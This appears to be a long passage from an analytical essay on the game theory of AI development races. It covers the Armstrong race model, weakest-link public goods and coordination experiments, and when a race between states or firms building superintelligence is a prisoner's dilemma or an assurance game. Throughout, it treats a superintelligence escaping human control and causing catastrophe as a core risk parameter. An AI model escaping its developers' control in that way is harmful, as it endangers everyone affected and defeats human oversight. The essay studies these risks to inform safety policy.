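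*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes a similar argument by comparing resources. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion, but it had not gained a durable lead in capability. *Against racing to AGI* adds that a decisive advantage may require a large lead, not just a certain level of capability. A rival that expected such a lead might respond with sabotage or even a military strike.

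In the Armstrong model, enmity is low when a lead soon disappears, because coming second does little harm to a team that will shortly have the same technology. When five teams know nothing about their capabilities and μ = 1, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.2 reduces the risk from 80% to zero. So if Arbel and Tokson are right, countries have much less reason to skimp on safety than they think.

But a race can happen without a final prize. In the experiment, unsafe development earned more in every round, apart from the prize at the end. A company could likewise profit from being ahead for a few months, even if it never secured a permanent lead. Arbel and Tokson accept that both sides have strong arguments about whether AI companies can protect their markets. They also observe that the leading laboratories change places on public leaderboards from month to month. If a lead of a few months is worth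 a lot, this resembles the case in which the leader takes the fewest precautions, when every team knows every other team's capability and the top two are close together.

Arbel and Tokson also warn that talk of a race can create one. If each country invests because it believes the other is racing, the investment looks like a threat and gives the other a reason to do the same. The incentive to race may then become real even if the original belief was false.

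People who think being first brings a lasting advantage have a good answer to the argument about leaks. They can say that past leads were short because humans did the research. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* says that if the best AI also improves AI fastest, the leader's advantage can only grow. A commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks and spying would also fall sharply, because humans would no longer hold the important secrets. It would be easier to stop a developer's own AI systems from leaking than to stop a whole industry of people.

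Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would have this effect. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity, and they think followers would catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. Whitfill suggests in a forum post that a follower could catch up even faster by using the leader's newest model to train the next one, without paying to develop any of the earlier models. This works only if the leader lets others use its best model, but Whitfill expects developers to use their best models internally.

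*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, models both possibilities. Two economies compete, and the leader starts ahead in technology, in how widely it uses AI and in hardware. The follower narrows these gaps by imitating and investing. The gaps widen if better AI speeds up AI research, if wider use produces useful experience, or if the leader spends its extra income on more hardware.

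Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with a wide range of assumptions. The follower's economy tended to catch up in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within twenty years, and 96% of these cases included AI progress that reinforced itself. In the rest, the gap also tended to grow, but after twenty years the leader was on average only about 30% richer. Lasting dominance was rare without self-improving AI, though reinvestment in hardware was sometimes enough to produce it.

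The simulations show what would follow if being ahead helped the leader pull further ahead, but they don't test whether it would. Nobody has good data on the most important quantities, so Sytsma chose wide ranges for them, and the resulting shares are not forecasts. His upper limit for self-reinforcing progress, for example, assumes that the leader keeps a quarter of its extra software speed after rivals have copied what they can. Arbel and Tokson would presumably expect it to keep less. The model also leaves out accidents and loss of control, so it gives the value of winning only if the system turns out to be safe.

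Copying is also the main obstacle to keeping a lead in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The essay argues that after AGI, economies may grow faster the larger they become, so an early lead keeps widening. It tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow all others combined, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. That would be hard while its own companies were competing to sell the technology abroad. The essay suggests that the most likely way to do it is for the United States and its allies to extend their export controls on AI chips.

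Chips are harder to copy than ideas. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that more computing power allows more experiments, which produce better algorithms and then a durable lead in AI. Anthropic thinks that tighter export controls and action against copying could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. The company develops AI models and would benefit from restrictions on Chinese competitors. But Arbel and Tokson also accept that leads can last for decades in fields such as advanced chipmaking equipment, which depend on factories, capital and practical know-how. Even Anthropic agrees with them that the competition has no finish line. The main remaining dispute is whether self-improving AI would make a lead in software last as long as one in hardware.

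Anthropic also says that a close contest would push companies to release models without prudent safety checks, and that a large lead would help efforts to engage China on safety. In the Armstrong model, too, a leader far ahead can take more precautions, but the model treats capability as given. A developer that drops its own precautions to gain a lead creates the danger that the lead was supposed to prevent.

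Even the prospect of a lasting advantage endangers safety only if dropping precautions helps a team win it. If computing power largely decides who comes first, as Anthropic's argument suggests, then μ is high and a developer gains little by dropping precautions. For five teams at full enmity, raising μ from 1 to 5 lowers the risk from 80% to zero if they know nothing about their capabilities, and from 83% to 39% if they know everything about them.

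## The weakest link, or restraint that needs everyone

In the Armstrong model, the losers' precautions make no difference, because the race ends when the first system is built. But if a carelessly built system could cause a disaster whenever it arrives, a developer that finishes fifth may be as dangerous as one that finishes first. Everyone's safety then depends on the least careful developer.

### Three ways to combine contributions

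Whether one careless developer can undo the others' work depends on the *aggregation rule*, the way separate contributions combine into a shared result. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three rules. Under the sum rule, the usual assumption in economics, everyone gets the total of all contributions. Under the minimum rule, or weakest link, everyone gets the amount of the smallest contribution. Under the maximum rule, or best shot, everyone gets the amount of the largest.

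Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest link with Anarchia, an imaginary low-lying island at risk from the sea. Brooks retells the story in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. Each inhabitant can build a dyke, but the whole island floods once the sea breaches the lowest one. Suppose five landowners build dykes along their own stretches of coast. If one builds a one-metre dyke and the other four build three-metre dykes, the island has one metre of protection, and those four have wasted two metres each.

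The same kind of work can fall under any of the three rules. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* gives the example of a walled city. If the strength of the wall depends on the total work of its builders, the sum rule applies. If the height of the wall varies and attackers can cross at the lowest point, the minimum rule applies. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, the maximum rule applies. If five builders put in 1, 3, 3, 3 and 3 units of effort, the city would get 13 units of protection under the sum rule, 1 under the minimum rule and 3 under the maximum rule.

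Many real cases lie in between. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a short correction to his original paper, describes a family of rules that rank the contributions from smallest to largest, multiply each by a weight and add up the results. The sum rule gives every contribution a weight of 1, while the minimum rule gives the smallest a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of zero.

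### Why free riding does not pay

In the earlier example of five safety research programmes, each costing its developer 10, a developer that stopped paying got 16 instead of 10. Now suppose the programmes are worth nothing unless all five are carried out, perhaps because each tests a different part of a shared safety system. Together they are still worth 20 to each developer, so if all five pay, each again ends up with 10. But a developer that stops paying can no longer benefit from the others' work, so it saves 10, loses 20 and ends up with zero.

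Under the weakest-link rule, nobody gains by giving more than the lowest contributor. Varian shows that with two people, each will match the other's effort up to a personal limit, beyond which more effort isn't worth it to them. Any level of shared effort from zero to the lower of the two limits is a Nash equilibrium, and both prefer the highest of these. Under the sum and maximum rules, by contrast, the person with the higher ratio of benefit to cost does all the work in Varian's model, and the other free rides.

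A weakest-link group can still do badly if its members differ. If they all have the same costs and benefits, the best equilibrium is also best for the group, however large it is. If their costs differ, the member with the highest costs limits the group's level of effort, although the best level depends on the average cost. A larger group is more likely to include a member with very high costs. Varian concludes that adding members makes a system less reliable under the minimum rule and more reliable under the sum rule.

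Even identical members may fail to reach the best equilibrium, because doing nothing is also an equilibrium. In the revised research example, a developer that pays loses 10 if any other developer doesn't. Paying is worthwhile only if there is a more than 50% chance that all four others will pay. If they decide independently, each has to be at least 84% likely to pay. With ten developers and the same payoffs, that figure rises to 93%. This is an assurance game with more players, and each additional player increases the confidence that everyone needs in each of the others.

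### One system is enough

If a single uncontrolled AI system can cause a catastrophe for everyone, restraint follows the minimum rule. If a developer that holds back counts as 1 and a developer that builds counts as 0, the minimum is 1 only if every developer holds back. Building the system follows the maximum rule, because one builder is enough, as in the unilateralist's curse.

A group can be unreliable even when each member is highly reliable. If each developer independently has a 95% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is 77% in a group of five, 60% in a group of ten and 36% in a group of twenty. For a 95% chance that none of ten developers will build the system, each has to be about 99.5% likely to hold back.

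These figures are for a single decision. If each developer has a 95% chance of holding back in a given year, and the years are also independent, the chance that all five will hold back for five years is 28%.

Improving the least reliable developer usually helps most. Suppose four developers are each 99% likely to hold back and a fifth is 80% likely to. The chance that all five hold back is then 77%. Making the first four perfectly reliable would raise that chance only to 80%, whereas making the fifth 95% reliable would raise it to 91%.

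As with the curse, the calculation is too pessimistic if the developers tend to hold back or fail together, for instance because they all obey the same law. But it still holds if they fail together only because one starts building and the others follow, since restraint had already failed when the first one started.

The minimum rule describes how restraint combines across developers, but not what a developer might gain by building. A landowner on Anarchia who builds a low dyke saves some effort and is then flooded with everyone else. An AI developer that builds alone might make a great deal of money before anything goes wrong, so the weakest link may also have a motive to race.

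### When the rule does not apply

The minimum rule may be wrong for AI if the risk grows with the number of systems. Suppose that each system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others. Five systems together then carry a risk of 22.6%, and if four of the five developers hold back, the risk falls to 5%. This is close to the sum rule, so free riding becomes a problem again. Each developer that holds back lowers everyone's risk by 4 or 5 percentage points, and each might prefer to leave that to the others.

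If each system instead has a 90% chance of causing a disaster, one system is almost as dangerous as five, so restraint by four developers achieves very little. The same is true at 5% if every system would fail because of the same hidden flaw, since the risk is then 5% whether one developer builds or all five do. The case for treating restraint as a weakest link is therefore strongest if a catastrophe is likely or if the developers' systems are likely to share flaws. People who think the risk is low and differs between developers have more reason to value an agreement that doesn't include every developer.

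Partial restraint can also delay the disaster, which may be useful even if it does not change the final result. If the only holdout is years behind the developers that stop, the disaster comes years later.

The harm may also not reach everyone. *Flooding and the weak link game* (2012), a blog post on the Anarchia story, describes landowners along a stream who must each clear debris from their own stretch. A blockage floods the people upstream of it but not those downstream. An AI system that harmed only its developer's own customers would be more like the stream than the island.

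The remaining exception is defence. Brooks argues that Anarchia is a poor example of a weakest link, because a landowner can build a dyke around all of his land, including the side that faces his neighbour. Brooks imagines a square island divided between two owners. An owner needs two side-lengths of dyke to guard only his own coast and three to enclose his land. The extra side-length keeps him safe whatever his neighbour does. This protects the island less efficiently, because the two owners would need five side-lengths between them instead of four, but either owner can protect his own land without the other's agreement.

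A careful AI developer with a large lead might similarly be able to use its own system to detect and stop dangerous actions by a rival's system. If this worked, safety would depend on the best defender rather than the most reckless developer. But the defence would have to be ready before the reckless system was, and work against whatever that system tried. The leader would also first have to build a very powerful system safely, which may be the step that everyone had reason to put off. Developers who believe in this defence therefore have a reason to race for the lead.

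### Why a link may be weak

A developer that takes too few precautions may be unwilling to take more, even if every other developer takes many. In Varian's terms, its personal limit is low, because it sees little benefit in safety or finds it very expensive. It may expect a large profit, or think the danger is exaggerated. Promises from other developers will therefore not change its behaviour.

Another developer may be willing to show restraint but unable to. It could decide not to release a dangerous system and then lose it to thieves because its security is poor. It could also go ahead with a dangerous system, believing it is being careful, because its tests missed a dangerous ability. Asking such a developer to sign a promise would help little, but giving it money, staff or better tests might. A developer with bad tests is also a likely victim of the unilateralist's curse, since it may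 honestly judge a dangerous system to be safe.

A third developer may be willing and able to hold back, but unsure whether the others will. It would do so if it expected them to, but it sees no point in restraint that someone else will make worthless.

These developers may look the same from outside, since each does less than the rest, but different things would make them do more. When the others visibly raise their standards, the unsure developer follows, the unable one tries and fails, and the unwilling one carries on as before. The difference also matters when designing treaties that need everyone to take part.

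### How people play weakest-link games

Hirshleifer expected people to do well under the minimum rule, since they gain nothing by free riding. Early experiments supported this. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested all three rules with pairs of players. When one player chose after seeing the other's choice, the results strongly supported the theory that free riding is lowest under the minimum rule and highest under the maximum rule. When both chose at the same time, they only partly achieved the theoretical ideal.

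Taking turns helps because it removes much of the doubt players face when they choose at the same time and have to guess each other's effort. In Varian's model, the player who moves first knows that the other will match any effort up to a certain limit, so neither has a reason to settle for less than the best equilibrium.

Guessing what everyone else will do becomes much harder in a large group. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had students choose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to each other. Each player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest level anyone in the group chose, minus 10 cents times their own level. Each player therefore earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a player who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

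*An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) reports that in groups of 14 to 16, first choices varied widely and then fell quickly. Within ten rounds, 72% of players were choosing the lowest effort. The experimenters then made effort free, so that choosing 7 could not lose anyone money, and by the fifth round 96% of players were choosing it. When effort cost money again, 84% dropped to the lowest level within five rounds, even though they had just seen that the group could do better.

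The players seem to have understood the game, since they changed their behaviour as soon as the risk disappeared. Their caution also made sense. Suppose a player has to choose between 7 and 1 and expects everyone else to choose one of the two. Choosing 7 earns 60 cents more than choosing 1 if all the others choose 7, and 60 cents less if any of them chooses 1. In a group of fifteen, choosing 7 is worthwhile only if each of the others is at least 95% likely to choose it. With one partner, 50% is enough.

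Pairs did far better if they stayed together. Within seven rounds, 90% of players with a fixed partner had reached the highest effort. Players who got a new partner every round showed no clear trend, so small group size was not the only thing that helped. A player with a fixed partner can accept a loss in one round to encourage a higher choice in the next, but this is pointless if the partner is about to change.

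Cartwright, Gillet and van Vugt (2013), in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*, note that groups of two and three usually do well, but effort in larger groups typically falls towards the minimum. They tested whether a leader could help groups of four by choosing first, in public. Some groups reached high effort this way, but most did not, and volunteers led no better than people picked at random. Cartwright and colleagues blame the leaders more than the followers. They also mention an earlier experiment in which having a leader read out a speech in favour of high effort worked in groups of two but not in groups of ten.

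Large groups do not always fail. Cartwright and colleagues list several things that have helped in other experiments, including temporarily raising the reward for success, letting people talk before playing, and letting them decide whether to join the game.

A more recent experiment tested what happens when nobody knows how much effort is enough. In *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) put 580 students in Vienna into groups of ten and gave each student 20 tokens. Under the minimum rule, everyone lost €15 unless each member contributed at least a certain number of tokens. Some groups knew that this threshold was 15. Others knew only that it was equally likely to be any whole number from 10 to 20. Under the sum rule, the group's total had to reach 150, or an unknown number from 100 to 200.

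Every student played once without communicating. They then moved to new groups, told each other how much they intended to give, and played again. These pledges were not binding. The table gives the average probability that a group reached its threshold.

| Rule | Threshold | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Known | 30% | 90% |
| Minimum | Uncertain | 2% | 15% |
| Sum | Known | 30% | 60% |
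| Sum | Uncertain | 37% | 50% |

With pledges and a known threshold, groups did better under the minimum rule than under the sum rule. This fits Hirshleifer's view that a weakest link discourages free riding. But uncertainty about the threshold cut the success rate under the minimum rule from 90% to 15%, and even when the threshold was known to lie between 14 and 16, the rate fell to 46%. Under the sum rule, uncertainty made no statistically significant difference.

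The average contribution hardly changed, but groups failed because a few members gave very little. When the threshold was uncertain, 5% of players under the minimum rule gave nothing, and 40% of groups were certain to fail because someone had given fewer than 10 tokens. The reliability arithmetic gives a similar figure, since a group of ten people who each have a 5% chance of giving nothing has a 40% chance of including at least one who does. Under the sum rule, other members could make up for these low contributions.

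Part of the drop may have been due to cost, because players who wanted to be certain of success had to give all 20 tokens when the threshold was uncertain, but only 15 when it was known. The last ten tokens were worth five times as much to them as the first ten. Also, only eight to ten groups played each version of the game. The sum-rule result is less secure than the minimum-rule result, because the earlier experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg on which this one was based found that uncertainty did great damage under the sum rule too. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that their players were more likely to keep their pledges than those in the earlier experiments.

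AI developers are closer to the groups with an uncertain threshold, because nobody knows exactly how capable a system has to be before it is too dangerous to build, or how much testing would make it safe. They also have far more to gain from breaking a pledge than students who could keep at most €6 worth of tokens. But there are fewer than ten of them in the five-developer case, they deal with each other repeatedly, and they can talk for longer than a single exchange of numbers. A clear shared standard might help them even if it is not exactly right. Varian similarly points out that a legal standard of care gives people a particular level of effort to aim for when many levels are possible equilibria.

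## When a race is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is an assurance game

In a weakest-link game, a player who expects everyone else to contribute has good reason to contribute too. An AI developer that expects every other developer to hold back may still want to build, because building alone could be very profitable. The developers face a prisoner's dilemma if each would build even then, and an assurance game if each would rather hold back too. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the August 2026 forum post that rejects the argument "if we don't build it, they will", uses a small model to work out which game applies.

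### Where the game changes

Two states, A and B, each choose whether to build a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at almost everything. If neither builds, each gets 0. If one state builds a system that stays under control, the builder gains *W* and the other state loses *W*. If the system escapes control, both lose *D*. The probability of escape, called the catastrophe probability *q*, is the same whichever state builds the system. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first, and only the first system affects the payoffs.

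On average, a state that builds alone gets (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, and the other state gets −(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. If both build, the expected gains from winning and losses from losing cancel out, so each gets −*qD*.

Suppose A knows that B will hold back. A gets 0 if it holds back too, so it gains by building only if (1 − *q*)*W* is greater than *qD*. Rearranging this gives

*q* < *W*/(*W* + *D*).

Now suppose A knows that B will build. The expected damage from a catastrophe, *qD*, is then the same whatever A does. Building gives A an even chance of winning instead of certain defeat, an expected gain of (1 − *q*)*W*. So A builds too, unless catastrophe is certain.

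Below the threshold, then, building is better for A whatever B does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, A does best by copying B, and the game is an assurance game. If *W* is 100 and *D* is 900, the threshold is 100/1,000, or 10%. With a catastrophe probability of 5%, the payoffs are:

| *q* = 5% | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −140, 50 |
| **A builds** | 50, −140 | −45, −45 |

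With a probability of 20%, they are:

| *q* = 20% | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −260, −100 |
| **A builds** | −100, −260 | −180, −180 |

When the risk is 5%, a state that builds alone expects to gain 50, because it has a 95% chance of gaining 100 and a 5% chance of losing 900. Both states therefore build, and each expects to lose 45. When the risk is 20%, a state that builds alone expects to lose 100, so its only reason to build is the fear that the other state will.

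The threshold depends only on how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good winning is. The threshold is 50% if the two are equal, and 1% if a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good. The post treats a ratio of nine as conservative, because a catastrophe here means humanity loses control of its future and probably dies out.

How bad it is to lose does not affect the threshold, because a state whose rival is holding back is in no danger of losing. But it does matter when the risk is very small. Suppose the winner gains 100 and the loser loses only 50. If *q* is below about 2.7%, each state would then prefer both racing to both holding back. This ordering is called Deadlock, and neither state would want an agreement.

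Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find a similar switch in a model they built at RAND. One of two countries is certain to develop AGI, and each chooses between a normal pace and a hasty one. Suppose being first is worth 100 and being second is worth 20, and a country that hurries alone raises its chance of being first from 50% to 80%, which is worth 24 to it. If haste imposes a shared loss of less than 24 on each country, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if the loss is greater, an assurance game. But if hurrying raises the chance of being first only to 55%, the switch comes at a loss of 4. A race can therefore be an assurance game even when the risk is modest, if speed has little effect on who wins.

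The forum post assumes that the first superintelligence can stop any later one from doing harm. If the second system could also cause a catastrophe, as in the weakest-link case, a state would add to the danger by joining a race that its rival had already started. Suppose each system escapes control independently and either escape is enough for disaster. If *W* is 100 and *D* is 900, a state does best by holding back when *q* is above 11.1%, whatever its rival does. The race remains an assurance game only when *q* is between 10% and 11.1%. A comment by the post's author makes the general point that the more dangerous the loser's system is, the wider the range in which holding back is best whatever the rival does.

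### How sure each state has to be

Above the threshold, an agreement can hold, but only if each state is confident enough that the other will hold back. In the forum post's model, holding back is better for A if *p*, the probability A assigns to B holding back, is greater than (1 − *q*)*W*/(*qD*). At the threshold, that expression equals 1, so A would need to be certain that B would hold back.

The confidence A needs falls as the danger rises, and it also depends on how bad losing is. In the middle column below, the harm from losing is 100, as in the tables above. In the last column it is 900, the same as the harm from a catastrophe.

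| Catastrophe probability | Confidence needed if losing costs 100 | Confidence needed if losing costs 900 |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 90% | 98% |
| 15% | 63% | 89% |
| 20% | 44% | 80% |
| 50% | 11% | 38% |

Fear of losing therefore never turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can make cooperation much harder. If two states both put the risk at 11% and dread defeat, each would hold back only if it were almost certain that the other would too, even though both would prefer that neither built.

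### Does survival outrank winning?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that people who want the United States to race have in effect described an assurance game. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to have it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and examine what else they imply.

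One consequence is a risk of war. A system that could defeat any military could probably disable a rival's nuclear deterrent, so a nuclear-armed rival might attack the data centres and chip factories before the project succeeded. Secrecy doesn't easily solve this, because a rival that can't spy on the project has more reason to attack, while one that can spy on it can steal the research and keep up.

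Loss of control also becomes more likely. A system would have to improve extremely fast to give one state a decisive advantage over all others, including those with their own advanced AI, so its developers would have little time to find new ways of controlling it. Even if they succeeded, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens, so an American victory might destroy the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

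In the forum post's model, the risk of war adds to *q*, and the danger to democracy reduces *W*. Suppose the project has a 5% chance of losing control and a 10% chance of provoking a war that is as bad as losing control. If the two risks are independent, the combined risk is 14.5%. With *W* at 100 and *D* at 900, this turns the prisoner's dilemma in the first table into an assurance game.

This argument depends heavily on the assumption that states care most about survival. A state that wants only to be safe gains little by dominating others if nobody threatens it, so *W* is small compared with *D* and even a slight risk is above the threshold. A state that wants dominance for its own sake has a larger *W* and may still prefer to build when its rival holds back. Katzke and Futerman also take no position on how likely loss of control is. Someone who thinks loss of control and the other two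 dangers are all very unlikely can accept their reasoning and still conclude that the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

They argue that inspectors would not have to catch every violation, because joint restraint is so much better than a race that a state should accept some doubt about its rival. But one of their examples shows that a state may still need to be very confident in its rival's restraint. In it, the United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if the United States does not. It regards Chinese success as no better than a loss of control, so it builds, because a 10% risk is better than a 20% risk. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too.

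Katzke and Futerman draw on research into why arms control is rare to assess whether inspectors could provide that much confidence. Inspections have to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that they expose its military secrets. This is easiest when inspectors can readily tell the technology apart from civilian ones and the state has not yet built it into its economy and armed forces. AI in general fails both tests, but they think a superintelligence project would pass them, because it would need the very largest data centres, which other states can observe from outside.

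They acknowledge that this might change if developers could spread training across many sites or use far less computing power. It would also change if companies reached superintelligence by steadily improving products they already sold. An inspector would then have to decide which of many commercial projects had gone too far.

### When one state is ahead

The models so far treat both sides alike. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* adds a leader and a laggard. Each state either races or pauses to make its system completely safe. If a state races and wins, its system has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure taken from surveys of AI researchers. If only one state pauses, it can still win, but racing multiplies the other state's odds of winning.

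A safe win is worth 1, and *C* is the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale. The paper's formulas give the following results if the loser gets nothing and racing multiplies a state's odds of winning by about 4.5. The first column shows the leader's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and the others show the values of *C* that lead to each outcome.

| Leader's chance | Both race | Either both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
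|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

The paper calls these four worlds Preemption, Trust, Subversion and Safe Harmony. A prisoner's dilemma is one form of Preemption, and Trust is an assurance game. Trust covers a wide range when the two states are evenly matched, but it disappears when one is far ahead.

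Subversion takes its place, with the laggard racing while the leader pauses. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning and a catastrophe counts as a loss of 2.5. The leader pauses even though it knows the laggard will race, because it will probably win anyway and wants to avoid causing a disaster. Racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The total risk of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% if both raced.

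More trust would not help in this case, because the leader pauses without any assurance and the laggard races even though it knows the leader has paused. Only the laggard's incentives need to change. If an agreement placed the same demands on both states, half the effort behind it would go to restraining the state that was already holding back.

The boundaries depend on the prize. For two states that are level, Trust begins at a cost of 1.6 if the loser gets nothing, but at 0.8 if the loser gets 30% of what the winner gets. Greater uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence has a similar effect, because it gives a state less reason to expect that sprinting will win the race.

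*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* concludes that there is little room for a moratorium now, but there may soon be more because people increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger. It cites the open letters of 2023, opinion polls, and the safety summits and government institutes that followed. These are fairly weak evidence of what states would do in a race, since a government gives up little by signing a declaration or opening an institute. The model also lets each state choose only once, so a leader that pauses cannot resume when it sees the laggard catching up.

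### When developers can watch each other

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time. They ask when profit-seeking firms would choose *pacing*, which means slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of it, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The firms care about no other effect of a disaster.

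Invented numbers can illustrate these results. Suppose developing at full speed raises a firm's own profit by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%. Safety research advances at half that speed, and any firm that gets ahead of it creates a constant yearly risk of disaster. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year. If both keep pace with safety research, their profits grow by 5%, so pacing is better for both only if it removes a risk of more than 5% a year.

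Below 5%, both firms race. Each earns more in a joint race than if both slowed down, so the game is closer to Deadlock than to a prisoner's dilemma. The public, which would suffer from the disaster but does not share the profits, might strongly disagree with their choice.

Between 5% and 10%, there are two stable outcomes, as in an assurance game: both firms race, or both pace. If its rival never slows down, a firm that paces gives up 10 percentage points of growth and lowers the risk only until the rival catches up. In this range, the temporary reduction in risk isn't worth the lost growth. Above 10% it is, so a permanent race is no longer stable, while both firms pacing still is.

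Faster safety research lowers both limits, because a firm then has to slow down less to stay safe. If safety research advanced at 90% of full speed, the limits would be 1% and 2% instead of 5% and 10%. Patience also helps if the danger grows as a firm gets further ahead of safety research, because a patient firm gives more weight to the greater dangers that come later.

A leader may also pause here while its rival races, but the consequences are better than in Subversion. Danger in this model depends only on the most advanced system, so the laggard adds none by catching up, and once it has, both firms can pace together. But if safety research is too far behind, the leader loses too much by waiting and keeps racing.

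All of this assumes that each firm immediately sees when the other speeds up. But AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a capability and revealing it. A firm can then speed up in secret and build a lasting lead before its rival notices and starts to race.

In the range where both outcomes were possible, pacing is now stable only if the delay is short enough. Suppose firms discount future profits by 30% a year and the other numbers stay the same. At a disaster risk of 7.5% a year, pacing is stable with a delay of up to about two years and eight months. At a risk of 5.5%, the limit is five months. These figures depend on the invented inputs, but the limit always shrinks to zero as the risk falls towards the point where both firms prefer to race.

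With a longer delay than this, a firm earns most by cheating, less if both pace, and still less if both race, as in a prisoner's dilemma. So with the same technology and the same danger, two firms can be in an assurance game when they can see each other's progress and in something much like a prisoner's dilemma when they can't. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators track their internal research. Firms can keep pacing regardless of the delay only if the risk is high enough, above 10% in the example.

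### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks that a safety treaty would be extremely unstable in a close race. In a 2024 passage quoted in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, he argues that a state that falls months behind might never catch up, so the incentive to break out of the treaty and race for superintelligence would be too strong, as would the fear that others would do the same. He adds that even climate treaties, which look much easier, have not gone well.

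The incentive to break out and the fear that the other side will do so are separate objections. The fear is what ruins cooperation in an assurance game, and better monitoring can reduce it. Only below the threshold does a side have an incentive to break out even when the other is certain to comply. That part of Aschenbrenner's argument therefore works only if a catastrophe is not likely enough, or not bad enough, to outweigh the prize.

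His point about speed is strongest as a reason to fear cheating. If AI systems began to improve AI rapidly, a cheat could gain a much larger lead from a few months of hidden work. Pacing could then last only if firms or states detected cheating much sooner. Katzke and Futerman would answer that nobody could hide such a large project, but inspectors would still have to find it and governments would have to respond before it succeeded.

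The forum post also quotes Hunter Ash, who argues that AI is nothing like nuclear weapons because a country that loses to a superintelligence cannot retaliate. A country can own nuclear weapons without using them, and is afraid to fire first because its victim would fire back. In Ash's view, building a superintelligence is more like firing a nuclear weapon than owning one. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the probability of catastrophe is well above 50%.

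Above the threshold, restraint depends on each state's fear of its own system, so it does not require a threat of retaliation. He may be right that the loser could not retaliate. That would make losing worse, so each state would need more confidence that the other will hold back. His figure of 50% is the threshold only if winning is as good as a catastrophe is bad.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* formalizes a similar worry. A state faces the same catastrophe whether it is first or second, so the catastrophe cancels out when it compares the two. Suppose a system is 80% likely to be safe and costs 10 to deploy, and the winner takes the whole prize. A state would rather be first whenever the prize is above 12.5, however bad a catastrophe would be. If a catastrophe means a loss of 900, deployment is worthwhile in itself only when the prize is above 237.5. When the prize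 is between these two figures, each state deploys at an expected loss because it expects the other to deploy. A worse catastrophe raises only the higher figure, so it widens this range without deterring either state.

The same cancellation occurs in the forum post's model. If B is going to build, *qD* drops out of A's decision, and A builds even at a catastrophe probability of 20%. But the post's threshold compares building with a world where nobody builds, whereas the preemption model compares it with coming second, because it assumes that the race has already begun and that the rival will accelerate by default. In that model, a state therefore can't expect its rival to hold back. If the model is right, a danger great enough to prevent a race from starting might do nothing to stop one already under way.

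Other sceptics put the probability of catastrophe very low. At 1%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma unless a catastrophe is at least 99 times as bad as winning is good. According to the forum post, however, people in charge of AI companies do not think the risk is that small. It reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have given figures of 10% or more, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said the risk is not zero.

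That reply is less reassuring if a catastrophe is only nine times as bad as winning is good. At a 10% risk, each side would then be exactly at the threshold and would need to be certain that the other would hold back. If a catastrophe were 99 times as bad, each side would need to be only 9% sure. The case for an assurance game is therefore much stronger if leaders see a catastrophe as far more than nine times as bad as winning is good, and it isn't clear that they do.

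One commenter on the post points out that the winner might control vastly more resources than exist on Earth today. A leader might also hope that superintelligence would let them live far longer. Either could make the gain from winning seem nearly as large as the loss from a catastrophe, or even larger. The post's author doubts that many government leaders think about life extension, but suspects that some heads of AI companies do.

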